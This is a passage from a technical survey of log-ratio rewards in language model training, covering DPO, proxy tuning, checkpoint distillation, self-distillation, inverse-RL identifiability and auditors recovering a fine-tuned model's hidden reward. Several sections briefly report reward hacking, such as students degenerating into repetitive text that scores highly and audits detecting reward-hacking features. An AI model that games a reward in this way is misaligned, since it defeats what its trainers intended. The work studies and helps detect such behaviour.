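The last column is the explicit reward minus 0.765, so it gives the same preferences and the same soft-optimal policy as the explicit reward. A language model could represent it, and it fits the comparison of "yes" with "no" equally well. Training with fixed embeddings doesn't produce it because that comparison never changes the logits of "certainly" and "nope". With enough comparisons that include those two words, the two kinds of model would give the same preferences.

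This limits what we can infer about people's preferences from a policy trained with DPO, because its log-ratios also depend on which words happened to appear in the training data. Someone who read the log-ratios in the table as rewards would conclude that people are indifferent between "certainly" and "nope". The log-ratios also determine what the policy writes, so Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on particular words could be another reason why DPO often does worse than two-stage training.

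On this evidence, an explicit reward model is better for ranking new responses to familiar kinds of prompts. Lin and colleagues recommend one for iterative DPO, in which a reward model labels the policy's new responses for the next round of training.

### Replications and a remedy in 2026

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found a similar gap on a different kind of test. Their benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as formality or length, and each prompt calls for one of the four. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers. The 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 project ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the project's DPO model. It picked the best of four responses 39.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the DPO model and 25% for random guessing.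 Both models have the same backbone, but Zhou and Li used public versions instead of training their own, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

The endogenous reward, which comes from a model's logits without further training, also did worse here. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it ranked 61.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.8% for the same model used as a generative verifier. On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward had scored higher.

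Some researchers use log-ratios to score parts of a response, such as individual tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites the poor generalization and high variance of these token-level implicit rewards as a reason to look for more stable ones.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the log-ratio itself isn't the problem. In the token-level theory, if the reward comes at the end, β times the sum of log-ratios up to any point equals the change in soft value since the prompt. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore score unfinished solutions correctly. But the DPO loss constrains only the total for a complete response, and the same total can be divided among the tokens in many ways.

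The IPVRM method takes solutions that a program has marked as correct or incorrect and trains the average log-ratio over every prefix to predict that mark. The experiments compare IPVRM with DPO and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model, on finding mistakes in the steps of math solutions and on choosing among 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions. Each cell gives the F1 score for finding mistakes, then the average accuracy of the chosen solutions, both out of 100.

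| Model | DPO | IPVRM | Explicit (Q-RM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 / 26.3 | 39.1 / 28.1 | 38.2 / 27.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 / 46.7 | 45.6 / 46.8 | 45.3 / 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 / 7.7 | 34.0 / 8.6 | 27.3 / 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 / 19.9 | 38.3 / 20.7 | 37.7 / 19.7 |

DPO was close to the explicit model at choosing complete solutions, which came from the same policy as the training data. On three of the four models, it was worse than the explicit model at finding mistakes, in a test where the solutions also had an unfamiliar format. IPVRM matched or beat the explicit model at finding mistakes on all four, so a linear head isn't necessary for good generalization of this kind. The tests don't isolate changes in wording, so they don't show whether IPVRM would also treat "certainly" like "yes".

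IPVRM's better token scores also helped in reinforcement learning. Qwen3 0.6B averaged 14.5% accuracy on five math benchmarks when trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Adding DPO's token scores lowered this to 14.0%, while adding IPVRM's raised it to 16.3%.

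## Log-ratios between checkpoints used as rewards

Anyone with two saved versions of a language model can compute a log-ratio between them, whatever training came between them. If the later version is soft-optimal relative to the earlier one, β times the log-ratio equals the reward from that training, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Several methods use this reward to steer or train a different model without repeating the original training on that model.

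### Adding one pair's log-ratio to another model

Fine-tuning a small model costs much less than fine-tuning a large one. Emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, takes a small model before and after fine-tuning and a large model that has only been through pretraining. It samples each token with probability proportional to

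π_large(token|s) × π_small,tuned(token|s) / π_small(token|s)

The ratio replaces exp(r/β) in the soft-optimal formula, so the result approximates the large model fine-tuned on the same reward at the same β. Because r and β enter the formula only as r/β, their separate values aren't needed.

In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but not which city is right. The large pretrained model has learned the city but doesn't reliably answer the question. Combining them gives the right city. Such combinations closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and the large tuned models across three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge.

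Proxy tuning applies the same formula to logits. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used it to steer Llama 2 70B with the 7B chat model and its pretrained version:

| Test | 7B, tuned | 70B, pretrained | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Grade-school math | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
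| True and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

Proxy tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap to the directly tuned model across five measures. It closed only about half of the gap in math, but scored higher than the directly tuned model on giving true and informative answers. It did even worse on code than on math. On one benchmark of Python problems, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 50.6%, below the 53.6% of the small code model that steered it.

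The formula requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. With this method, a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the pretrained Llama model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

### Step scores from final answers

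Log-ratios can also score unfinished solutions. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model so that the log-ratio of a whole solution predicts whether its final answer is correct. The log-ratio of the first few steps then serves as their score, without anyone having labeled those steps.

This works because, for any policy π, the ratio π/π_ref for an unfinished text equals the average of π/π_ref over the reference's completions of that text. In the four-response example with β = 1, the ratio is 0.5 for ba and 4.5 for bb, and the reference follows an opening b with a or b equally often. The average is therefore 2.5, which matches the ratio for the opening b (5/8 divided by 1/4).

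On the MATH benchmark, these step scores outperformed the baselines. Extra training on step labels brought no further improvement, and adding solutions per problem helped more than adding problems. PRIME, a 2025 method, uses such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that PRIME derives them during the run from outcome labels alone, and keeps only problems that the policy answers correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others.

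The identity also holds for a badly trained policy, so it doesn't guarantee good step scores. If the ratios for whole solutions are wrong on the other completions that the reference policy could produce, the score of the unfinished solution is wrong too.

### Direct on-policy distillation

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy tuning need three models every time they generate text. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, instead train the log-ratio into the larger model. They start with a small model that has been through reinforcement learning, the teacher π_T, and its earlier version π_Tref. The student, which may already be better than the teacher, starts as π_S. Its reward is the teacher's log-ratio:

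Δ(x,y) = log( π_T(y|x) / π_Tref(y|x) )

The student maximizes E_π[Δ(x,y)] − α KL(π ‖ π_S). Here α is the weight on the student's own penalty, and β remains the weight in the teacher's training. This is the usual objective with Δ as the reward, π_S as the reference and α as the temperature, so its optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) exp( Δ(x,y)/α ) = π_S(y|x) ( π_T(y|x) / π_Tref(y|x) )^(1/α)

If the teacher is soft-optimal for a reward r, then Δ = r/β − log Z_T(x), where Z_T is the partition function from the teacher's training. That term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are normalized, leaving

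π*(y|x) ∝ π_S(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/(αβ) )

In theory, then, the student ends up where reinforcement learning on the teacher's reward would have taken it with a penalty of weight αβ.

### The token-level shortcut

During training, the student writes up to 2,048 tokens of a solution to a math problem, and no program checks the answer. At each position, both versions of the teacher score the student's 16 most likely next tokens. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive log-ratios and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, weighted by the student's probabilities.

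The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its token log-ratios, so maximizing Δ exactly would credit each token with its own log-ratio plus those of all the tokens after it. Feng and colleagues ignore the later log-ratios. If the penalty also applies one token at a time, the student's target at each position is π_S(π_T/π_Tref)^(1/α), normalized over next tokens. Emulated fine-tuning samples from this distribution with α = 1.

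The four-response example can illustrate the shortcut's drawback. Suppose the teacher's two versions are the reference and the soft-optimal policy from that example. If the student starts with b 80% of the time and follows it with a second b 80% of the time, it already writes bb more often than the teacher does.

| Student | Probability of bb |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64 |
| After imitating the teacher | 0.563 |
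| Whole-response target, α = 1 | 0.941 |
| Token-level target, α = 1 | 0.927 |
| Whole-response target, α = 2 | 0.842 |
| Token-level target, α = 2 | 0.830 |

Imitation makes this student worse, while using the log-ratio as a reward improves it. The shortcut falls slightly short because token scores are shaped rewards, which include the prospects for the rest of the text. The score of an opening b is based on the small reference writing the rest. The reference writes the second b only half the time, so the score understates how much an opening b is worth to the student.

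There is also an argument for ignoring later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* points out that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps with spuriously high scores.

### Results on competition math

The main teacher is JustRL-1.5B, a math model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. Another teacher, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, was trained from a different starting model on a different training set and scores 72.5%. Each cell gives accuracy before and after training the student.

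| Student | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | JustRL | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | JustRL | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | JustRL | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | QuestA | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | QuestA | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

The results for Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B with the JustRL teacher are the most informative because both students already outperformed the teacher before training. When R1-Distill-7B imitated JustRL directly, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's score. Using the log-ratio as the reward instead raised it to 63.1%. Each exam has only 30 problems, but the gains appear in all ten comparisons.

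Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, excluding the teacher's training. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the teacher took about 15 days on 32 GPUs. The method therefore requires little compute if a suitable teacher already exists, or if several students can share one.

Feng and colleagues also made a comparison that includes the time spent training the teacher. They ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model, which took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, and the same number on R1-Distill-7B, which took about 320 hours. Training R1-Distill-7B on the small model's log-ratio gave higher accuracy than training it directly, even after adding the transfer time.

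### Teachers trained without a penalty

The derivation assumes that the teacher was trained with a KL penalty, but none of these teachers was. He et al. report training JustRL without a KL loss or entropy regularization. *QuestA* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) also left out the KL loss. Feng et al. set the KL coefficient to zero for the teachers they trained themselves.

Without a penalty, β is zero and r/β is undefined. An optimal teacher would give wrong answers no probability, and the formula would not determine how the teacher divides probability among correct ones. The actual log-ratios are finite because training stopped early, and they also depend on the learning rate and the algorithm's limits on each update.

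Feng and colleagues' experiments show this dependence. They took teachers from the same run after 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 steps, all trained on the same reward. The 300-step teacher gave a weaker signal than the teachers from 900 steps onward. If log-ratios encoded only the reward, all five teachers would have worked equally well.

So the paper's statement that the log-ratio is mathematically equivalent to the teacher's training reward doesn't apply to its experiments. The formula for the student's target still holds, because it treats Δ as a reward regardless of where Δ came from. The students' improvement on AIME is the evidence that Δ is a useful reward.

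### A scale the checkpoints don't reveal

Even if the teacher were trained perfectly with a penalty, the two checkpoints would determine only r/β, as the taxi drivers' routes did. The student's effective penalty, αβ, is therefore unknown, and an α that suits one teacher may be too weak or too strong for another. In experiments with fixed values of α, the best value differed between teacher-student pairs.

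Feng and colleagues adjust α during training instead. After each batch, they compute the average log-ratio of the student's candidate tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. They raise α by 1% if the average is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5. Raising α holds the student back when it already favors tokens that the teacher's training promoted, while lowering α lets it move away from tokens that the training suppressed.

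An identity helps to explain where this leads:

E_π[ log( π_T/π_Tref ) ] = KL(π ‖ π_Tref) − KL(π ‖ π_T)

If the average covered every token, a value of zero would mean that the student was equally far from both versions of the teacher. The controller pushes the average toward zero, and in the experiments the average moved in that direction. But the controller uses only the sign of the average, so it doesn't estimate β, and the theory doesn't show that accuracy is best at zero.

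For some pairs, a higher average log-ratio came with lower accuracy, which is a reason not to treat the log-ratio as a score to maximize. Longer training texts had a similar effect. After 40 steps with 6,000-token texts, Qwen3-1.7B had moved further in the teacher's direction than with 2,000-token texts, but its average accuracy on the two exams was lower (45.6% compared with 48.8%). Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long solution, the student's text is unlike anything the small models would write, so their log-ratio becomes large and unreliable.

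### A demonstration in place of the optimal policy

The two policies in a log-ratio can also be the same model with different prompts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this to learn from demonstrations, and present it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. If π_k is the current model and π* the soft-optimal policy relative to it, the reward is β log(π*/π_k) plus a constant. Nobody knows π*, so they replace it with the current model after it has read a demonstration c of a good answer:

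r(x,y,c) = log π(y|x,c) − log π_k(y|x)

This substitution is called the in-context assumption, and it relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. On average, a policy-gradient step on this reward is the same as a step that reduces the KL divergence from the current model to the model with the demonstration in its prompt. The formula omits β, which makes no difference if the weight on the penalty is adjusted to match.

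The assumption requires the model with the demonstration to get close to the highest possible reward and to stay close to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both requirements with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the task of choosing the correct call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% when given a demonstration for each one. To check whether it was only copying the correct answer from the demonstration, the researchers read 50 of its explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them.

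Closeness was measured by KL divergence from the original model, which was 0.68 nats with the demonstration and 1.26 nats after ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. This shows that the demonstration changes the model less than fine-tuning does, but not that the change is as small as the formula requires. A policy that always succeeds where the original succeeds 42% of the time must diverge from it by at least −ln 0.42, or 0.87 nats per response. The reported 0.68 nats is below this minimum, so the success rates and the divergence probably come from different sampling settings or units.

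The trained models did well:

- *New facts.* After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of test questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions that relied on the same facts, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.
- *Medical reasoning.* The demonstrations gave answers without the reasoning behind them. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by more than a quarter. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length.
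- *Three skills in sequence.* The model kept its earlier skills while learning new ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost them.

The benefit of self-distillation depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. On science questions, a 3B model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7B model gained four points and a 14B model gained seven. Training also took about four times as long. The best results came from using the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the derivation, so the reward formula doesn't exactly describe the best-performing method.

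The log-ratio also reflects effects of the demonstration that are unrelated to quality. A model given a demonstration may begin its answer with "Based on the text...", and the trained model sometimes copied such phrases even though its prompt contained no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely removed the problem.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to feedback. The model attempts a programming problem, reads the resulting error message and rescores each token of its attempt. Each token's advantage is the log-ratio of its new probability to its old one. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. To keep training stable, the researchers updated the rescoring model more slowly than the policy and used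 a symmetric divergence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use a similar log-ratio without any training. They compare a model's probabilities with and without a stated preference, such as a dislike of games in a request for enjoyable ways to study math, and pick the best of several responses by the score

log π(y|x) + λ log( π(y|x, preference) / π(y|x) )

The unknown β multiplies every score equally, and the shaping terms cancel between responses to the same prompt, so neither affects the ranking. The developer still has to choose λ, which sets how much the preference counts.

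### When the signal collapses

A student model's reward, when computed from probabilities, can keep rising while its answers get worse. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, study ordinary distillation, in which the student writes solutions and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. They interpret the teacher's log-probability as a reward, with an entropy bonus, and don't subtract the log-probability of an earlier checkpoint.

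When JustRL's starting model learned to imitate it, accuracy on three years of AIME rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%. The student hit the length limit in 99.4% of its responses and was severely repetitive in 38%, whereas the teacher hit the limit in only 2.1% and was never severely repetitive.

The training loss converged smoothly in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem, but the problem was visible before training. Among the untrained student's responses, those that scored highest under Qwen3-4B were the longest and most repetitive. This is probably because a capable model can predict the next token of repetitive text with near certainty, even if it would never start repeating itself. A teacher that writes well may therefore still assign probabilities that make a poor reward for another model's text.

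Excluding responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four math exams from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already fine-tuned on good solutions avoided the collapse altogether and gave 16.4%. Subtracting the log-probability of an earlier checkpoint, as Direct-OPD does, might also help, since both checkpoints would assign high probability to repetitive text, but these experiments didn't test that.

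Amplifying a log-ratio is also risky. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested ExOPD, which multiplies the log-ratio by a factor λ to push a student past its teacher. Each student started from its teacher's earlier checkpoint, π_Tref, so the target is π_Tref(π_T/π_Tref)^λ. This is Direct-OPD's target with α = 1/λ, so the table's λ of 1.25 corresponds to an α of 0.8. The table's scores are averages over three sets of competition problems.

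| Model | Before training | Teacher | Imitation (λ = 1) | ExOPD (λ = 1.25) | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 48.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.1 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

ExOPD fell below the teacher for all four models, and for Qwen3-4B it ended 14 points below the untrained student. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise, because ExOPD estimates each update from a single sampled token and the variance of the added part of the reward grows with (λ − 1)². They measured a 12.6-fold increase in total variance from λ = 1 to λ = 2.

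This can't be the whole explanation, because plain imitation, where the added part is zero, also left three of the four students worse than before training. The result also may not carry over to Direct-OPD, which averages over 16 candidate tokens at each position and so avoids much of the sampling noise.

RIDE, the paper's alternative, applies the same idea to the models' hidden embeddings. Reinforcement learning moved the teacher's embeddings in some direction, and RIDE trains the student's embeddings toward points slightly further in that direction. The student scored above the teacher for all four models, though for three of them the margin was within one standard deviation across training runs. RIDE requires the student and the teacher to start from the same checkpoint, so it can't transfer a small model's improvement to a larger one.

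## What the cases share and where they differ

All nine cases use the soft-optimal formula, but they start from different evidence and produce different outputs. In the table, a "uniform" prior means the method has no reference policy.

| Case | Evidence | Prior | Unit of choice | Must transitions be deterministic? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Uniform | Route, or single action in the causal version | Yes, except in the causal version | Reward |
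| KL-penalized fine-tuning | Scores | Model before fine-tuning | Response | Only for the response-level formula | Policy |
| DPO | Comparisons | Model before preference training | Response | Yes | Policy with an implicit reward |
| DPO read token by token | Comparisons | Model before preference training | Token | Yes | Policy whose log-ratios give advantages |
| KLPO | Scores | Recent copy that generated the data | Response or token | Not at the token level | Policy |
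| Contrastive preference learning | Comparisons of segments | Uniform, or a reference policy | Action | No | Policy whose log-probabilities give advantages |
| Next-token training read as reward inference | Demonstrations | Uniform | Token | Yes, to score a response | Policy whose logits serve as soft Q-values |
| Implicit and explicit reward models | Comparisons | Reference model for implicit, none for explicit | Response | Only for the implicit model | Scores for new responses |
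| Log-ratios between checkpoints | Two checkpoints | The student's starting model | Response in theory, token in practice | Yes | Policy for another model |

DPO needs deterministic transitions even though it treats a response as one action, because a tool or a user may supply part of the text.

### Forward and backward

KL-penalized fine-tuning and KLPO use the formula to get a policy from a known reward. The taxi model and the reward reading of next-token training use it in reverse, to infer a reward from behavior. DPO and contrastive preference learning fit a reward to comparisons but write it in terms of a policy, so fitting the reward also produces the policy. Checkpoint methods infer a reward from the teacher, then use it to get a policy for the student.

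Incomplete training hurts reward inference more than it hurts the policy's performance. In the earlier example, where training stops when bb has a probability of 0.3, the inferred reward gap between bb and aa is only half the true gap. But the policy's average reward minus penalty is 0.553, or 80% of the maximum of 0.693.

Forward use is also easier to check than backward use. Anyone with the reward can score the policy's responses. In backward use, a policy's soft-optimality can't confirm that the inferred reward is right, because every policy is soft-optimal for its own log-ratios.

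### What one policy leaves undetermined

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They study decisions with an entropy bonus, a known β and a discount factor γ below one, which shrinks later rewards. Choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then makes the policy soft-optimal and gives each state s the soft value v(s):

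r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The remaining n numbers are the soft values, which is why v is free. Reward shaping has this same freedom, and it means that even perfect knowledge of one policy can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows.

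When an action's result is random and the reward also depends on the next state, a soft-optimal policy leaves more of the reward undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the policy determines such a reward only up to shaping and up to any redistribution among an action's possible results that keeps its average the same. For the earlier tool call, which succeeds half the time, moving the reward of ln 9 from success to failure would leave the policy unchanged.

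Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every compatible reward gives the same answer to how much better one policy is than another, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Every compatible reward also gives the same prediction of what the agent would do if one of its options were removed. For these purposes, the logarithm of the policy can replace the unknown reward.

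A change in the environment removes this protection. If the tool begins to succeed 90% of the time, a soft-optimal agent calls it with probability 0.644 under the true reward and 0.237 under the reversed reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result for rewards that can depend on the next state. Wherever the probabilities of an action's results have changed, for any average value we choose, some reward fits the old behavior perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The old data then provide no guarantee about the new environment.

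### What further evidence would settle

Cao and colleagues also prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward together determine that reward up to a constant, if the agents face sufficiently different environments or discount the future differently.

In the tool-call example, the call's log-ratio is 0.288 below the safe reply's when the tool succeeds half the time, and 0.591 above it when the tool succeeds 90% of the time. This rise of 0.879 comes from moving 40 percentage points of probability from failure to success, so a success must be worth 0.879/0.4 = 2.197 (ln 9) more than a failure. This rules out the reversed reward.

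Cao and colleagues point out that the calculation is stable only if the environments differ enough. Here, an error of 0.01 in the measured rise changes the inferred gap by only 0.025, but with success rates of 50% and 51%, it would change the gap by 1.

Comparing soft-optimal policies under different discount factors can reveal where in a response the reward falls. The earlier example gave bb a total reward of ln 9 in three ways, all of which led to the same undiscounted policy. The table gives the soft-optimal probability of starting with b for each, using the original reference and β = 1.

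| Where the reward falls | No discounting | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the last token | 0.625 | 0.427 | 0.25 |
| Half on each b | 0.625 | 0.564 | 0.5 |
| On the opening b, with a refund if a follows | 0.625 | 0.691 | 0.75 |

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also analyzes two experts who differ only in their discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when some ambiguity remains despite a second policy, which happens if shaping the reward one way in the first setting and another way in the second can give identical results. For the two-token responses, this is possible only by adding one constant to the reward for every first token and another to the reward for every second token, which never changes the ranking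 of responses.

These results offer little help with a finished language model, because an auditor rarely has a second model trained on the same hidden reward with a different discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that a single agent with a deadline is sometimes enough, since its policy changes as the deadline approaches. But their proof requires every state to be reachable at the same step, and language models don't meet this condition because a three-token prefix can occur only after three tokens.

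Comparisons of fragments are a more practical source of evidence. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward only up to shaping, while comparisons of all possible fragments determine it completely for every transition that can occur. Someone comparing openings a and b would choose b with probability 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 under the three rewards in the table. These comparisons distinguish the rewards only if people judge by the reward collected so far. If they judge by regret, the probability is 5/6 under all three rewards.

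The result also assumes unlimited comparisons and Bradley-Terry noise. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only the order of their preferences. Knowing that people prefer a success to the safe reply, and the safe reply to a failure, isn't enough to decide whether to call a tool that works half the time.

### The wrong prior

The identifiability theorems assume the prior is known. The next table shows the effect of assuming the wrong prior. Two observers see the soft-optimal policy for the four responses and know that β = 1. One divides the policy's probabilities by the true reference probabilities before taking logarithms, while the other assumes a uniform prior and uses the log-probabilities directly.

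| Response | True reward | Inferred with the true reference | Inferred with a uniform prior | Policy after retraining on the uniform-prior reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | −0.693 | −1.386 | 0.533 |
| ab | 0 | −0.693 | −2.079 | 0.133 |
| ba | 0 | −0.693 | −2.773 | 0.033 |
| bb | 2.197 | 1.504 | −0.575 | 0.300 |

If we use the true reference, we recover the true rewards minus ln 2, the usual constant for the prompt. Using the uniform prior instead makes aa look better than ba and shrinks bb's lead, as in the earlier examples.

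In general, the error is β log(π_ref/π_assumed), up to a constant. A response will look better than it is if the true reference gives it a higher probability than the assumed one does. More data from the same policy won't reduce this error.

The last column shows the effect of retraining from the original reference with the mistaken reward. The reference's preference for aa counts twice, once through the penalty and once through the reward. The probability of bb falls from 0.5625 to 0.3, and aa becomes the most likely response. Retraining with the correctly inferred reward would reproduce the original policy.

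### The wrong temperature

A wrong β does less harm, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor. If the observer assumes β = 0.1 when the true value is 1, the inferred reward gap between bb and aa is 0.22. The ranking is still right, but the predicted chance that people prefer bb falls from 90% to 55%. Assuming β = 2 gives a gap of 4.39 and a predicted chance of 98.8%.

If the observer infers a reward with the wrong β and then trains a new policy with the same β, the error cancels. The error matters when the observer uses the reward to predict people's choices or combines it with another reward measured in its own units. Methods that use pairs of checkpoints also leave the reward's scale unknown.

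### Policies that aren't soft-optimal

Backward use also assumes that the policy is soft-optimal. Skalse and colleagues warn that real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process exactly, and they leave the study of the consequences to future work.

A small change in how the agent plans can distort the inferred reward. Suppose an agent ignores future penalties when it chooses its first token, so it exponentiates the ordinary optimal value instead of the soft one. It then opens with b 75% of the time. Its log-ratios are −1.099 for aa and −0.511 for ba, so an observer who assumes soft-optimality would conclude that ba's reward is 0.588 higher than aa's, although the true rewards are equal. The observer could not detect this mistake from the policy.

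The inference also fails when the agent is deterministic. If a model always writes bb, every reward that ranks bb first, by any margin, fits equally well.

### Recovering a fine-tuned model's reward from outside

Auditors can infer the reward used to fine-tune someone else's model from samples alone, without seeing the model's probabilities. Suppose they have one response from the fine-tuned model and one from its reference, and the two are bb and aa in unknown order. The chance that the fine-tuned model writes bb and the reference aa is 0.5625 × 0.5 = 0.281. The chance of the reverse is 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.031. The odds are nine to one, the same as the Bradley-Terry odds for the true rewards. A network trained to tell which response came from the fine-tuned model therefore learns r/β, up to a constant for each prompt.

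Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tested this kind of recovery where they knew the original reward. They fine-tuned small models with a KL penalty to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model family, they then generated 20,000 pairs of responses, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original, and trained a second reward to rank the fine-tuned model's response higher. Their "failure-aware" methods put extra weight on pairs that the second reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, and find these pairs using either toxicity labels or the second reward's own scores.

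STARC error measures the distance between the recovered and true rewards after removing differences in scale and zero point. It is zero for a perfect match and can't exceed 2. These results are for Pythia-410M:

| Method | F1 for classification | STARC error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, using labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
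| Failure-aware maximum entropy, using labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The paper's text reports the lowest STARC error for the version without labels, but its table shows the opposite. The two methods that were best at classification had the highest errors in recovering the reward. If the rewards were normally distributed, an error of 0.628 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80 with the true reward, and an error of 0.850 to about 0.64. The lowest errors came from methods that used toxicity labels, which an auditor would have only after guessing what the reward measures.

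The recovered rewards were still useful for training. Retraining a model on a failure-aware reward cut its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the true reward.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, shows the ambiguity directly. The researchers recovered rewards that classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for a 70-million-parameter model and 89% for a 410-million-parameter one. They saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight versions for the smaller model had similarly high F1 scores but assigned quite different magnitudes, with some mainly penalizing toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it offers several plausible accounts of human preferences, but it is a weakness for an auditor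 because the model was trained on only one reward.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards to show the ambiguity. They add the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrows each time. Training on the distribution's average reward after the first round led to reward hacking, with repetitive text and abrupt endings. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. But the method covers only rewards that are linear in a fixed set of text features, and the distribution can narrow around the best of these even if the true reward isn't among them.

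On a helpfulness task, the recovered reward ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the best possible score. In the four-response example, even the true reward would score only 72% at distinguishing the fine-tuned model's responses from the reference model's, counting ties as half. This is because the two models often produce responses with equal reward.

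The best reported match comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. Their network picks out the fine-tuned model's response from a set whose other responses all come from the original model. The recovered reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. Policies trained on it won close to half of their comparisons with the original fine-tuned models. The researchers also broke the reward into separate features and, using a small set of known examples of reward hacking, identified the features responsible with over 90% precision.

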